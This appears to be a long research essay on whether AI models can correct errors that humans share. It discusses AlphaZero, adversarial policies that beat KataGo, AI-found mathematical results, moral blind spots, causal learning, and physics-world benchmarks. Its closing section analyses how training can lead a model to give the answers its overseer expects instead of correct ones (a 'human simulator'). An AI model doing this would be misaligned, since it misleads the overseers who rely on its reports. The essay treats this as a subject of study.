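Ke Jie's "completely wrong" is too strong, at least for chess. DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero had rediscovered common human ideas about openings, king safety and pawn structure. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could recover many human concepts from the network's internal activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. AlphaZero also had its own habits, such as a tendency to push pawns at the edges of the board, which Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) mention in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

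The published version of that study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), examined whether people could learn such ideas. The researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with lines it had searched and rejected, and looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that distinguished them. They called each pattern a concept. They kept a concept only if training on examples of it improved an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and if the concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

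Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of these concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles. After studying its solutions, they found its move in 24 of 51 new puzzles on the same concepts, and all four improved. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's new position made it possible to sacrifice the queen several moves later.

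Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. There was no comparison group, the new puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Still, the study suggests that human players could understand some of what AlphaZero found, but had missed it because the moves violated principles they normally trust.

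### Blind spots that self-play leaves behind

Self-play can also produce errors that no human would make. KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by self-play and is much stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat it. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the new program.

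The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo defends the ring too late and loses all of it. Human players can see the danger, and experts learned to beat KataGo this way without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs.

KataGo probably kept this weakness because it learned from games against itself. If both players misjudge rings, neither is likely to attack one, so training rarely includes a game that is lost through the mistake. The rules would have scored such a game correctly, but a checker corrects only the errors that a model's own attempts expose. An error shared by both sides can therefore persist through millions of games of self-play, much as an error shared by all humans can persist in the scientific literature.

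Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*. They examined a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on hand-built examples of the attack, put another version through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. The programs had learned to recognise particular rings but not how to handle rings in general. The researchers knew exactly what the problem was and the rules of Go scored every game perfectly, so the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to remove a model's blind spots one at a time.

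### Does a checker count as contact with the world?

Hubert and colleagues describe Lean's results as "grounded feedback", and Lean does reject a model's invalid proof, no matter how many mathematicians would have accepted it. In *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, who put an argument from one of his own papers through Lean and found a gap in a step that had seemed clear.

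A checker doesn't observe anything. The rules of Go determine whether an early corner invasion is a good move, so someone with unlimited time to think could have worked this out from an ancient rulebook. AlphaZero's games gave it no information beyond what the rules implied, but they made it practical to work out some of those implications.

Whether a model needs contact with the world depends on where the error is. A checker can be enough if people have drawn the wrong conclusion from rules or axioms they accept, but it can't help if the premises are wrong about the world. A proof assistant in 1800 could have verified every theorem that follows from Euclid's axioms, but it couldn't have tested whether physical space obeys them. Lean also doesn't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematicians who posed the problem intended.

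### A conjecture most specialists believed

The best recent example of a model overturning a shared belief comes from the planar unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

Erdős used a square grid. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point away from the edge has 16 neighbours at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and the numbers in each pair can be swapped and either can be negative. Shrinking the grid turns √65 into one unit. Larger numbers can be sums of two squares in more ways, so larger grids allow more neighbours per point, but the number of neighbours grows very slowly. The grid gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant, and the exponent approaches 1 as *n* increases. Erdős conjectured that no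 arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that the exponent approaches 1 even for the best arrangements. The best proven upper limit was *n*^(4/3).

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + ε) unit distances, for arbitrarily large *n* and a fixed ε above zero. The first explicit values of ε were tiny, but the mathematician Will Sawin soon reached an exponent of 1.014114, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026). At that rate, a trillion times as many points gives each point about 1.5 times as many neighbours at unit distance, on average. The true maximum is still unknown.

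Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) they also explain what specialists had believed. Noga Alon calls Erdős's conjecture the common belief and thinks every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Thomas Bloom says most of the effort probably went into proving it. Timothy Gowers had thought about it a little, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. A related conjecture, which would follow from Erdős's, had already turned out to be true, and he had taken this as a sign that Erdős was right.

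The model's construction replaces the grid's whole numbers with number fields, which are richer systems of numbers. Mathematicians had considered this, but Sawin explains why they would have given up. The natural approach is to choose one number field and take more and more points from it, but every field gives exactly Erdős's old result. That calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of fields. The model nevertheless used a sequence of increasingly complex fields and kept the range of the points fixed. These points form regular lattices in spaces of more and more dimensions, and the right projection onto a plane preserves the unit distances.

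Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample. He considered using increasingly complex fields but found the idea "very scary", because such calculations take a long time and often fail. According to Bloom, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove it, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know a specialised branch of number theory. The model's written reasoning is mostly a search for a counterexample, and it includes the conclusion "Number fields deserve a closer look."

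Gowers measures a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to find it. The first hint would be to look for a counterexample. Choosing between proof and disproof normally takes one bit of information, but this hint carries more when experts expect the conjecture to be true. For someone who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, the hint would carry −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits. Gowers suspects the whole list of hints would still be fairly short, since many of the ideas were already in print. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the right group of experts could have found a counterexample a month earlier if they had looked for one, but that they had no particular reason to look.

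Human experts checked the proof. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to read it, and he was soon convinced. Victor Wang says the verification went smoothly because the simplified version is only a few pages long. A valid proof convinces people even if they expected the opposite result, and this one was short enough that people who had believed the conjecture could confirm within weeks that it was false. By contrast, doctors took more than a decade to accept that bacteria cause most ulcers.

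*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, later reached the same central approach in 15 rounds of exploration. This suggests that the discovery wasn't a fluke of one model. But the researchers chose a problem they already knew had a counterexample, and the work they describe is a draft.

The unit distance case is close to a collective blind spot, but people knew the question was open, and Erdős had offered $500 for an answer either way. Someone gave the model the problem, so it didn't have to notice the question itself. It proposed the better answer and proved it by combining existing concepts. Burtsev and colleagues argued in June 2026, after the result, that no AI system had yet invented the kind of radically new concept that the deepest advances require.

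### Refuted beliefs and neglected problems

Many of AI's other successes in mathematics involve problems that few people had worked on. Litt observes that AI has produced its best independent mathematics by going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. This gives obscure questions much more attention, but it doesn't show that a model can resist a common belief, because there may be no mistaken belief about a problem that nobody has tried.

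Some problems listed as open had already been solved. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions that Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, didn't know about. This was useful, but the error was only in that website's list.

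On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results.

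Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others. A sign error in one paper had invalidated its argument and affected two related papers. So several papers by one model can share an error with a single cause, as textbooks can. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit with catching the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

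About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the ones that nobody has formalised. These may be slow to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. So the collection is best seen as a mix of formally checked results and claims awaiting review.

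It is also hard to tell how many of these results correct a shared belief. Several mathematicians suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with some of the questions, because they are so specialised or go against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model may also have done some of the noticing, which people did in the unit distance case. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model didn't solve too, which would show how often it pursued an unpopular answer and failed.

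### Ethics without a checker

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that our own society is probably committing some serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it. His first argument is that most past societies did so, often with the approval of thoughtful people, so it would be surprising if ours were the exception. Believing that we have already corrected the worst errors doesn't show that we are an exception, since people in many earlier societies could have believed the same.

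His second argument is that a society could be wrong about many things, including who matters morally, what harms them, and what it owes to people in other countries and future generations. Even if each possible mistake is unlikely, the society may be likely to be making at least one. For illustration, with 15 independent possible mistakes, each 5% likely, the chance of making at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Real moral mistakes are not independent, since several might depend on the same question about animals, for example. That would lower the chance of making at least one, though it could still be high. Williams concludes that looking for such mistakes is urgent, and that society should keep the resources and flexibility to change course when it finds one.

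A model could help expose shared errors by searching for inconsistencies, since people often state a general principle and defend a practice that violates it. In 1775 the English writer Samuel Johnson asked why the loudest demands for liberty came from slave owners. He needed no new observations to see the conflict between the American colonists' principles and their conduct. A model could make such comparisons across far more writing than any person can read, and might find conflicts that nobody has pointed out.

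An inconsistency shows that at least one belief has to change, but not which one. Abolitionists appealed to the principle that all men are created equal and rejected slavery. In 1848 John C. Calhoun, an American senator who defended slavery, rejected the principle instead. Both positions removed the contradiction, so a proof assistant would have accepted either as consistent. If a society's principles are wrong in the same way as its practices, there may be no contradiction to find.

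Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) identify a deeper difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider a system that tries to work out what people value by watching what they do. People make mistakes, so the system has to explain their behaviour using both a reward function *R*, which represents what they want, and a planner *p*, which represents how they turn wants into actions, mistakes included:

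*p*(*R*) = observed behaviour

Many different combinations of what a person wants and how she acts on it can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a woman smokes every day. She may want to smoke and be acting rationally, want to be healthy and be failing to resist, or want nothing and smoke out of habit. Any behaviour can be explained by a perfectly rational person who wants exactly what she does, or by a perfectly irrational one who wants the opposite. We cannot determine which explanation is right by observing more of her smoking.

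Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, doesn't help here. The "rational smoker" explanation needs only a description of her behaviour and a short rule that she wants whatever she does. The "pure habit" explanation is equally short. Both of these absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, whereas a realistic account of human desires and weaknesses is probably more complicated. To reach the realistic account, the system needs assumptions about which actions are mistakes, and it can't get those from behaviour alone.

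Human text can help, because the woman may write that she wishes she could stop smoking. But writing is also behaviour, so a reader still has to assume that her regrets reveal more about her values than her smoking does. Most people would make that assumption, and a language model can learn it from them. The assumption works well for smoking because people broadly agree about addiction. It is less reliable for a moral blind spot, where people express no regret and their shared assumptions about what counts as a mistake may be wrong. For example, nineteenth-century slave owners' letters could record both their conduct and their sincere approval of it.

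*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) draws on the history of moral change instead. It provides nine centuries of text and 18 language models, each adapted to the writing of one century. It then tests whether an AI system can keep up with changing values, predict how they will change next, and handle the influence its own answers may have on them. The aim is to keep AI systems from entrenching present-day values.

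This makes moral change measurable, but it tests for what people came to believe next rather than for what is right. A system would score well for predicting the end of legal slavery, but also for predicting the enthusiasm for eugenics in the early twentieth century. Someone has to decide which changes were progress, and they will judge by present-day values. The historical models were also adapted from modern Llama models, so they may retain later moral ideas even after training on old text.

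Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that models could make moral blind spots harder to find. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues argue that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from text that those users have influenced. In records of real conversations with GPT models, they found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out. Other changes at the same time, such as in who used the models or what for, may explain the drops. But if this feedback loop is the cause, future human text will contain fewer dissenting views of the kind that helped people recognise earlier moral errors.

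## What changes when a model can test its beliefs against the world?

Observations can provide more direct evidence against a factual error than against a moral one, but how much a model learns from them depends on what its developers let it do. They can train it on recorded outcomes, such as what happened to patients after they left hospital. They can also let it choose experiments, either in a simulator, which calculates the results, or with laboratory equipment, where its choices have physical effects. Recorded outcomes are the cheapest option and have already exposed systematic mistakes by doctors. Their main weakness is that they often fit several explanations equally well.

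### Watching and intervening

Imagine a survey of 100 people that records who carries bacteria in the stomach and who has an inflamed stomach lining.

| | Inflamed | Not inflamed |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | 40 | 10 |
| No bacteria | 10 | 40 |

Inflammation is present in 80% of people with the bacteria and 20% of people without them. Perhaps the bacteria cause most of the inflammation. Or perhaps something else inflames half of all stomachs, and the bacteria then settle in 80% of the inflamed ones and 20% of the healthy ones. Both explanations predict exactly these numbers, so a bigger survey of the same kind wouldn't show which is correct.

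Now suppose researchers choose people at random and give them the bacteria. If bacteria cause the inflammation, about 80% of these volunteers should end up with it. If they don't, the figure should be about 50%, the same as in the whole population. The standard notation marks the difference with the word "do":

P(inflamed | bacteria) = 0.8 under both explanations

P(inflamed | do(bacteria)) = 0.8 if bacteria cause inflammation, 0.5 if they don't

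Finding inflamed stomachs in 16 of 20 volunteers would be about 47 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. Marshall carried out this kind of intervention on one person, himself, when he drank the bacteria.

A model trained only on text can learn about cause and effect from any intervention that somebody has published. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system that only finds patterns in data can't reason about interventions, whatever it optimises, which would mean that a text-only model could never learn what causes what. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads it.

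Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a learner can pick up the skill of experimenting from records alone. They built small systems of five linked variables, A to E, with different links each time. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see which others it affected, then used what it had found to push a chosen variable as high as possible. The learner was trained only to imitate records of the expert. In those records, D never influenced E. The researchers then gave the learner systems in which D was the main influence on E and let it act for itself. It ran the experiments, found the link and used it, with scores close to the best possible. In a follow-up, they found that watching the new systems without intervening was not enough.

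A similar test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Chinchilla had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples that covered two of these properties, and the test used the third. Chinchilla could handle the new property only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

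These were tiny systems with few possible experiments, and the paper does not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. But if this finding holds more widely, Silver and Sutton's argument needs narrowing, because a model may be able to learn from text how to test a belief and need the world only to find out the result.

### Outcomes that experts had overlooked

Recorded outcomes can reveal an error in experts' judgements, as they did in a study of knee X-rays. Doctors commonly grade the severity of knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Earlier research suggested that the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress or social isolation. That conclusion is justified only if the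 grade captures every source of pain within the knee.

A team of computer scientists, economists and a physician tested this in a 2021 study. They had X-rays of 4,172 patients and each patient's own pain score for each knee. They trained a neural network on about 25,000 of the X-rays to predict the pain score, then tested it on 1,295 patients it had not seen. In this test group, Black patients' pain scores averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Comparing patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade reduced the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while comparing patients with the same predicted pain score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. So the X-rays contained signs of pain that the grade left out.

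The network predicted pain better than the grade did even among Black patients alone, and within other groups, which suggests it wasn't just recognising a patient's race from the image and guessing the pain from that. The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. When the researchers removed all Black patients from it, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for equally large training sets that included them.

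If the team had trained the network on the doctors' grades, the network would have copied the omission. Two knees with the same grade would have had the same correct answer, even if one hurt much more, so training would have taught the network to ignore any differences between them. A network that reproduced the grades perfectly would have explained 9% of the gap, the same as the grades. Grades are also easier to get than pain records, because hospitals already store X-rays with the radiologist's reading but seldom with a record of the patient's pain.

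The researchers in this study suspected the scale themselves and chose pain as the thing to predict. The network's predictions then gave good evidence that the scale misses something, but the researchers could not work out which features of the knee the network was using. The predictions also accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the scale's grade. Because the study used recorded outcomes, it can't show that surgery would help the patients whose pain the scale had missed.

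Two members of the team, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, used outcomes to look for errors in how emergency doctors decide whether to test a patient for a blocked coronary artery, the usual cause of a heart attack. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019) covers 246,265 emergency visits to one large American hospital. The researchers trained a model on two-thirds of the data to predict test results from only the information available when the doctor decided. They then compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions about the remaining patients.

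Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low. By the researchers' estimate, 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life they saved. Doctors also didn't test many of the patients whom the model rated as high-risk. That alone doesn't prove a mistake, because a doctor can see how ill a patient looks and the model can't. For some patients, the researchers also had electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Adding these to the model lowered its risk estimate for all the highest-risk untested patients, so the doctors had probably been acting on real information that the original model lacked.

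The researchers therefore looked at what happened to the high-risk patients who weren't tested. Within thirty days, these patients had serious heart problems at rates well above the level at which existing guidelines recommend testing, and about a third of those events led to death. For stronger evidence, the researchers compared hospital shifts with different testing rates. Patients don't choose their shift, so this comparison works roughly like a randomized experiment. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were 2.5 percentage points (32%) less likely to die in the following year. Across all patients, more testing made no clear difference.

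Doctors seem to make these errors partly because they use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. A model trained to predict whom doctors test would have learned the same habit. The heart study also avoids some of the usual weakness of recorded data, because differences between shifts acted as accidental interventions. Such accidents can't help with a treatment that no doctor tries. If nobody at a hospital gave ulcer patients antibiotics, its records would include no treated patients to compare with the others.

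Neither of these models was a language model, and neither had learned a mistaken medical theory from books. A model trained on human text starts with beliefs that may conflict with the outcomes it sees, so it matters whether the model will give those beliefs up.

### Letting go of familiar physics

Zhang (2026) examined this in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* by describing imaginary worlds to three leading models of the time. In one world, a push determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so F = *mv* replaces Newton's F = *ma*. A block moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops the instant they let go. Another world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because it belongs above. The models' training text describes this theory many times, nearly always as wrong. In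 Decay World, the hardest, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second, including the swing of a spring and the temperature of a sealed cup.

The models received ten or twelve observations in everyday language and had to work out the rules without using any physics term on a banned list. In separate sessions, they then rewrote the rules precisely, used them to make predictions about new situations, and reviewed their own work for errors. A trial passed only if the rules, the rewritten versions and every prediction were right. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to be concise and well organised.

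| | F = *mv* | Aristotle | Decay World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 passed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 passed | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro passed | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All three passed | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Trials with acceptable rules at the first step | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

The pass rates make the models look more reliant on real physics than they were. GPT-5.5 found the right rules for F = *mv* and made the right predictions in all five trials, and failed three only because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. The ban on physics terms was also strict, so mentioning a banned idea in order to reject it still counted as using it. In the Aristotelian world, this counted against Claude when it wrote that it would not "silently import a standard-physics answer", such as a feather falling just like an iron ball. Gemini's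 failures are better evidence of reliance on real physics. In four of its five trials in the first world, it read the observations as if F = *ma* still held.

In Decay World, none of the 60 numerical predictions had a quantity changing in the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong amount. The models had typically treated energy as the quantity that decays and calculated everything else from it, although no observation suggested this. A spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, so if the swing shrinks by 1% per second, the energy shrinks by about 2%. A model that calculates from energy will therefore get different rates for quantities that should all decay at the same rate. A model can state an unfamiliar rule and still revert to familiar physics when it calculates.

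The models rarely caught this. Across the three worlds, 30 trials contained a mistake in the rules or predictions, and in 22 of them the model reviewed its own work and reported none. With only five trials per model in each world, Zhang treats all these figures as descriptive, not as reliable rankings. They suggest that a model can accept evidence against a belief without removing that belief from the rest of its reasoning. That would matter a good deal for a real shared error, because later papers build on it without mentioning it.

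The models in that study could not ask for more evidence. ARIA, a British research agency, built simulated worlds where AI agents could choose what evidence to gather. Its system, Albert, splits a scientist's work among several roles, all played by a language model. One proposes hypotheses and experiments, another picks which to pursue, and another operates the simulated instruments. Albert had up to 24 hours in each of five worlds, and each world had about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth.

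In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every rule in a world of causal relationships, where GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. Newer models did much better than those of 2025. But ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world and did not penalize wrong rules, so a system that submitted five correct rules and twenty false ones would have had a perfect score. This scoring is reasonable for measuring whether a model can find a rule at all, but a scientist given those twenty-five claims about a real organism would still have to work out which were true.

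*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about this and also measures whether the choice of experiments helps. It has 22 simulated worlds with strange forces, some of which involve invisible particles or an extra dimension. An agent places test particles, sees noisy measurements of how they move, and repeats this over several rounds. It then has to submit a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. The agent passes only if the program is accurate on new particles and a language model, using a guide written by experts, accepts the explanation.

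Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26% of the worlds with one attempt and half of them with five. GPT-5.5 passed 22% with one attempt and 36% with five. Both models did worse when the researchers replaced their experiments with random ones, so they were choosing informative experiments at least some of the time. The open models gained almost nothing from choosing their own experiments. Opus kept improving as it got more rounds, whereas GPT-5.5's explanations hardly improved after the fourth. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 settles on a law early and then adjusts the numbers in it.

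Many failures came from experiments the agents didn't think to run. In one world the force changed over time, and an agent that measured at too few moments never found out. The laboratory in Perth made a similar mistake when it kept throwing out its culture plates after two days. But the agents had an advantage over the people in Perth, because they were told in their instructions that the laws of physics "may differ from those in our own" universe. Neither set of simulated worlds tests whether a model will start to doubt a belief when nobody has suggested that it should.

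A model that can test its beliefs against the world may often fail to revise them. Wiemann and colleagues cite an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues of AI agents' written reasoning across eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and changed a belief because something had refuted it in only 26%, even where their final answers were right.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong law

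In *DiscoverPhysics*, GPT-5.5 predicted the particles' motion more accurately than any other model, but Opus explained the worlds slightly better. Good predictions are only limited evidence of understanding. Astronomers using Ptolemy's model made useful forecasts of the planets for centuries, even though the model wrongly put the Earth at the center of the universe.

In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha tried to get a language model to go beyond that kind of astronomy. He simulated thirty years of daily sightings of the Sun and a Mars-like planet from an Earth-like one, removed all the labels, and gave the data to ChatGPT Pro as measurements from a "nanocircuit". Kepler had used similar but much less precise data to find that planets move in ellipses. In 67 minutes, the model tried combinations of circles much like Ptolemy's, and then one equivalent to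 a planet circling the Sun. When the fit was imperfect, it added more circular motions and never tried combining ellipses.

This was one run, and Panchekha thinks he may have made the task too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere. Kepler, unlike the model, also knew he was looking at planets. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what models can do, but it illustrates how a flexible method can keep improving its fit while its basic assumption goes unexamined.

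The experiment on simulated planets by Mullainathan and his colleagues, which found a different wrong law of gravity each time, is better controlled. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a small network of the type used in language models on the coordinates of planets in ten million simulated sequences. It learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers implied. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

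*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the network's answers implied a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all wrong. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

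A test on the board game Othello suggests why. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones. When researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but their wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Training had preserved only the information needed to predict the next move. Grounded feedback has the same limit, because it corrects an error only if the error changes something that somebody measures.

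A leading language model, which has also learned from written physics, might do better. Vafa and colleagues note that a network with Newton's laws of motion built in has recovered the law of gravity from orbits. But people had already supplied most of the theory to that network.

Rewarding a model for short-term results could protect a shared error, as the treatment of ulcers shows. Drugs that reduce acid heal most ulcers within weeks, but the ulcers often return when patients stop taking the drugs. Suppose that in 1980 a hospital had rewarded a model for every ulcer that healed within six weeks. The model would have learned to prescribe these drugs, and each success would have seemed to confirm that acid was the cause. A reward for patients who were still well after a year would have been much more informative, but only if the model had also tried an antibiotic on some of them.

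### What people still decide

A simulator calculates the consequences of rules that its builders wrote. That works for invented worlds, where the builders know the truth, but a simulator of the real world contains their mistakes. Only physical experiments can reveal facts that nobody built into the simulator. A simulated stomach built in 1975 would have had acid but no bacteria, so no experiment on it could have revealed the bacteria that live in real stomachs.

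Some AI systems already do part of this work. Zhang describes Coscientist, which let a language model schedule chemical syntheses in 2023, and Robin, which combines reading, hypotheses and data analysis to look for treatments for an eye disease. Zhang thinks these systems all work within a theory that people fixed in advance, and knows of no AI system that has gone from raw observations to a complete physical theory by itself. Correcting a shared error requires much less than that. Warren, for example, needed no new theory of medicine to see bacteria on a slide. But a system asked for a drug candidate can succeed without contradicting what specialists believe, so its successes are little evidence of whether it would contradict them.

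Physical feedback is also only as reliable as the instruments and procedures that produce it. A robot in Perth that followed the usual two-day routine would have recorded the same 34 negative cultures as the human staff did. Those results, though accurate, would have supported a false belief. The robot would have had an advantage only if it had thought of changing the routine and been allowed to do so.

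People also decide what counts as the outcome. In slides for the talk *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) asks which variable an AI system for heart attacks is predicting. A heart attack is a blockage in an artery, but a dataset might record only a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, or a pattern on an electrocardiogram. A model trained to predict the pattern would learn nothing about blockages that don't produce it. The knee study succeeded because its designers chose the patients' pain over the radiologists' grade as the outcome, which they could do because someone had recorded both.

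Some outcomes are too rare for a model to learn much from its own experience. If one treatment harms 1 patient in 1,000 and another harms 2 in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Other outcomes take too long to observe. A developer who wants to train a model this month can't wait ten years to see whether its advice prevented a disease, and will be tempted to ask experts to rate the advice instead. The reward then depends again on what those experts already believe.

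## Who can tell a discovery from a mistake if the overseers share the blind spot?

An overseer is the person or model that judges whether an answer is right. If there is no outcome to check the answer against, an overseer can often only compare it with their own belief. On a question with two possible answers, this gives four cases.

| | Overseer's belief is right | Overseer's belief is wrong |
|---|---|---|
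| **Model's answer is right** | Overseer accepts a correct answer | Overseer marks a discovery as an error |
| **Model's answer is wrong** | Overseer catches an error | Overseer passes a shared error as correct |

An overseer who shares the blind spot can see only whether the model agrees with them. A discovery and an ordinary mistake look the same to this overseer, because in both cases the model gives an answer the overseer thinks is false.

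Overseers are usually sensible to reject a model's answer when it contradicts their own. Suppose an overseer is right on 98% of questions and a model on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 questions, they will disagree on about 116. The model will be wrong in 98 of those cases and right in 18. An overseer who rejects all 116 answers is right 84% of the time, but loses every discovery. Rewarding the model for disagreeing would mostly reward mistakes.

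### How training can hide a discovery

Rejecting a discovery once does limited harm, since someone else may look at it again, but training the model on that rejection does more harm because it changes what the model says afterwards.

Suppose an overseer marks answers to 100 questions and has false beliefs about five of them. A model that can work out all 100 correct answers will get 95 rewards if it gives them, and 100 if it gives the answers the overseer expects. Training therefore pushes the model towards the expected answers, which differ from the correct ones only on the five questions where the model could have corrected the overseer.

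The rewards also don't show what has changed inside the model. It may no longer be able to work out the five answers, or it may have learned to predict the overseer's answers and give those instead. Alignment researchers call a model that does the second a "human simulator". Yudkowsky's actress, who can reproduce a man's mistakes without making them herself, would get a perfect score from this overseer.

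### Strong students with weak supervisors

A strong model doesn't always copy a weaker supervisor, though. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small language model in place of the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, to estimate the best it could do. They then calculated how much of the gap the weak labels had closed:

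gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (best accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70%, and the same student trained on correct answers 80%, the gap recovered is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of the gap.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. They usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to real oversight. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

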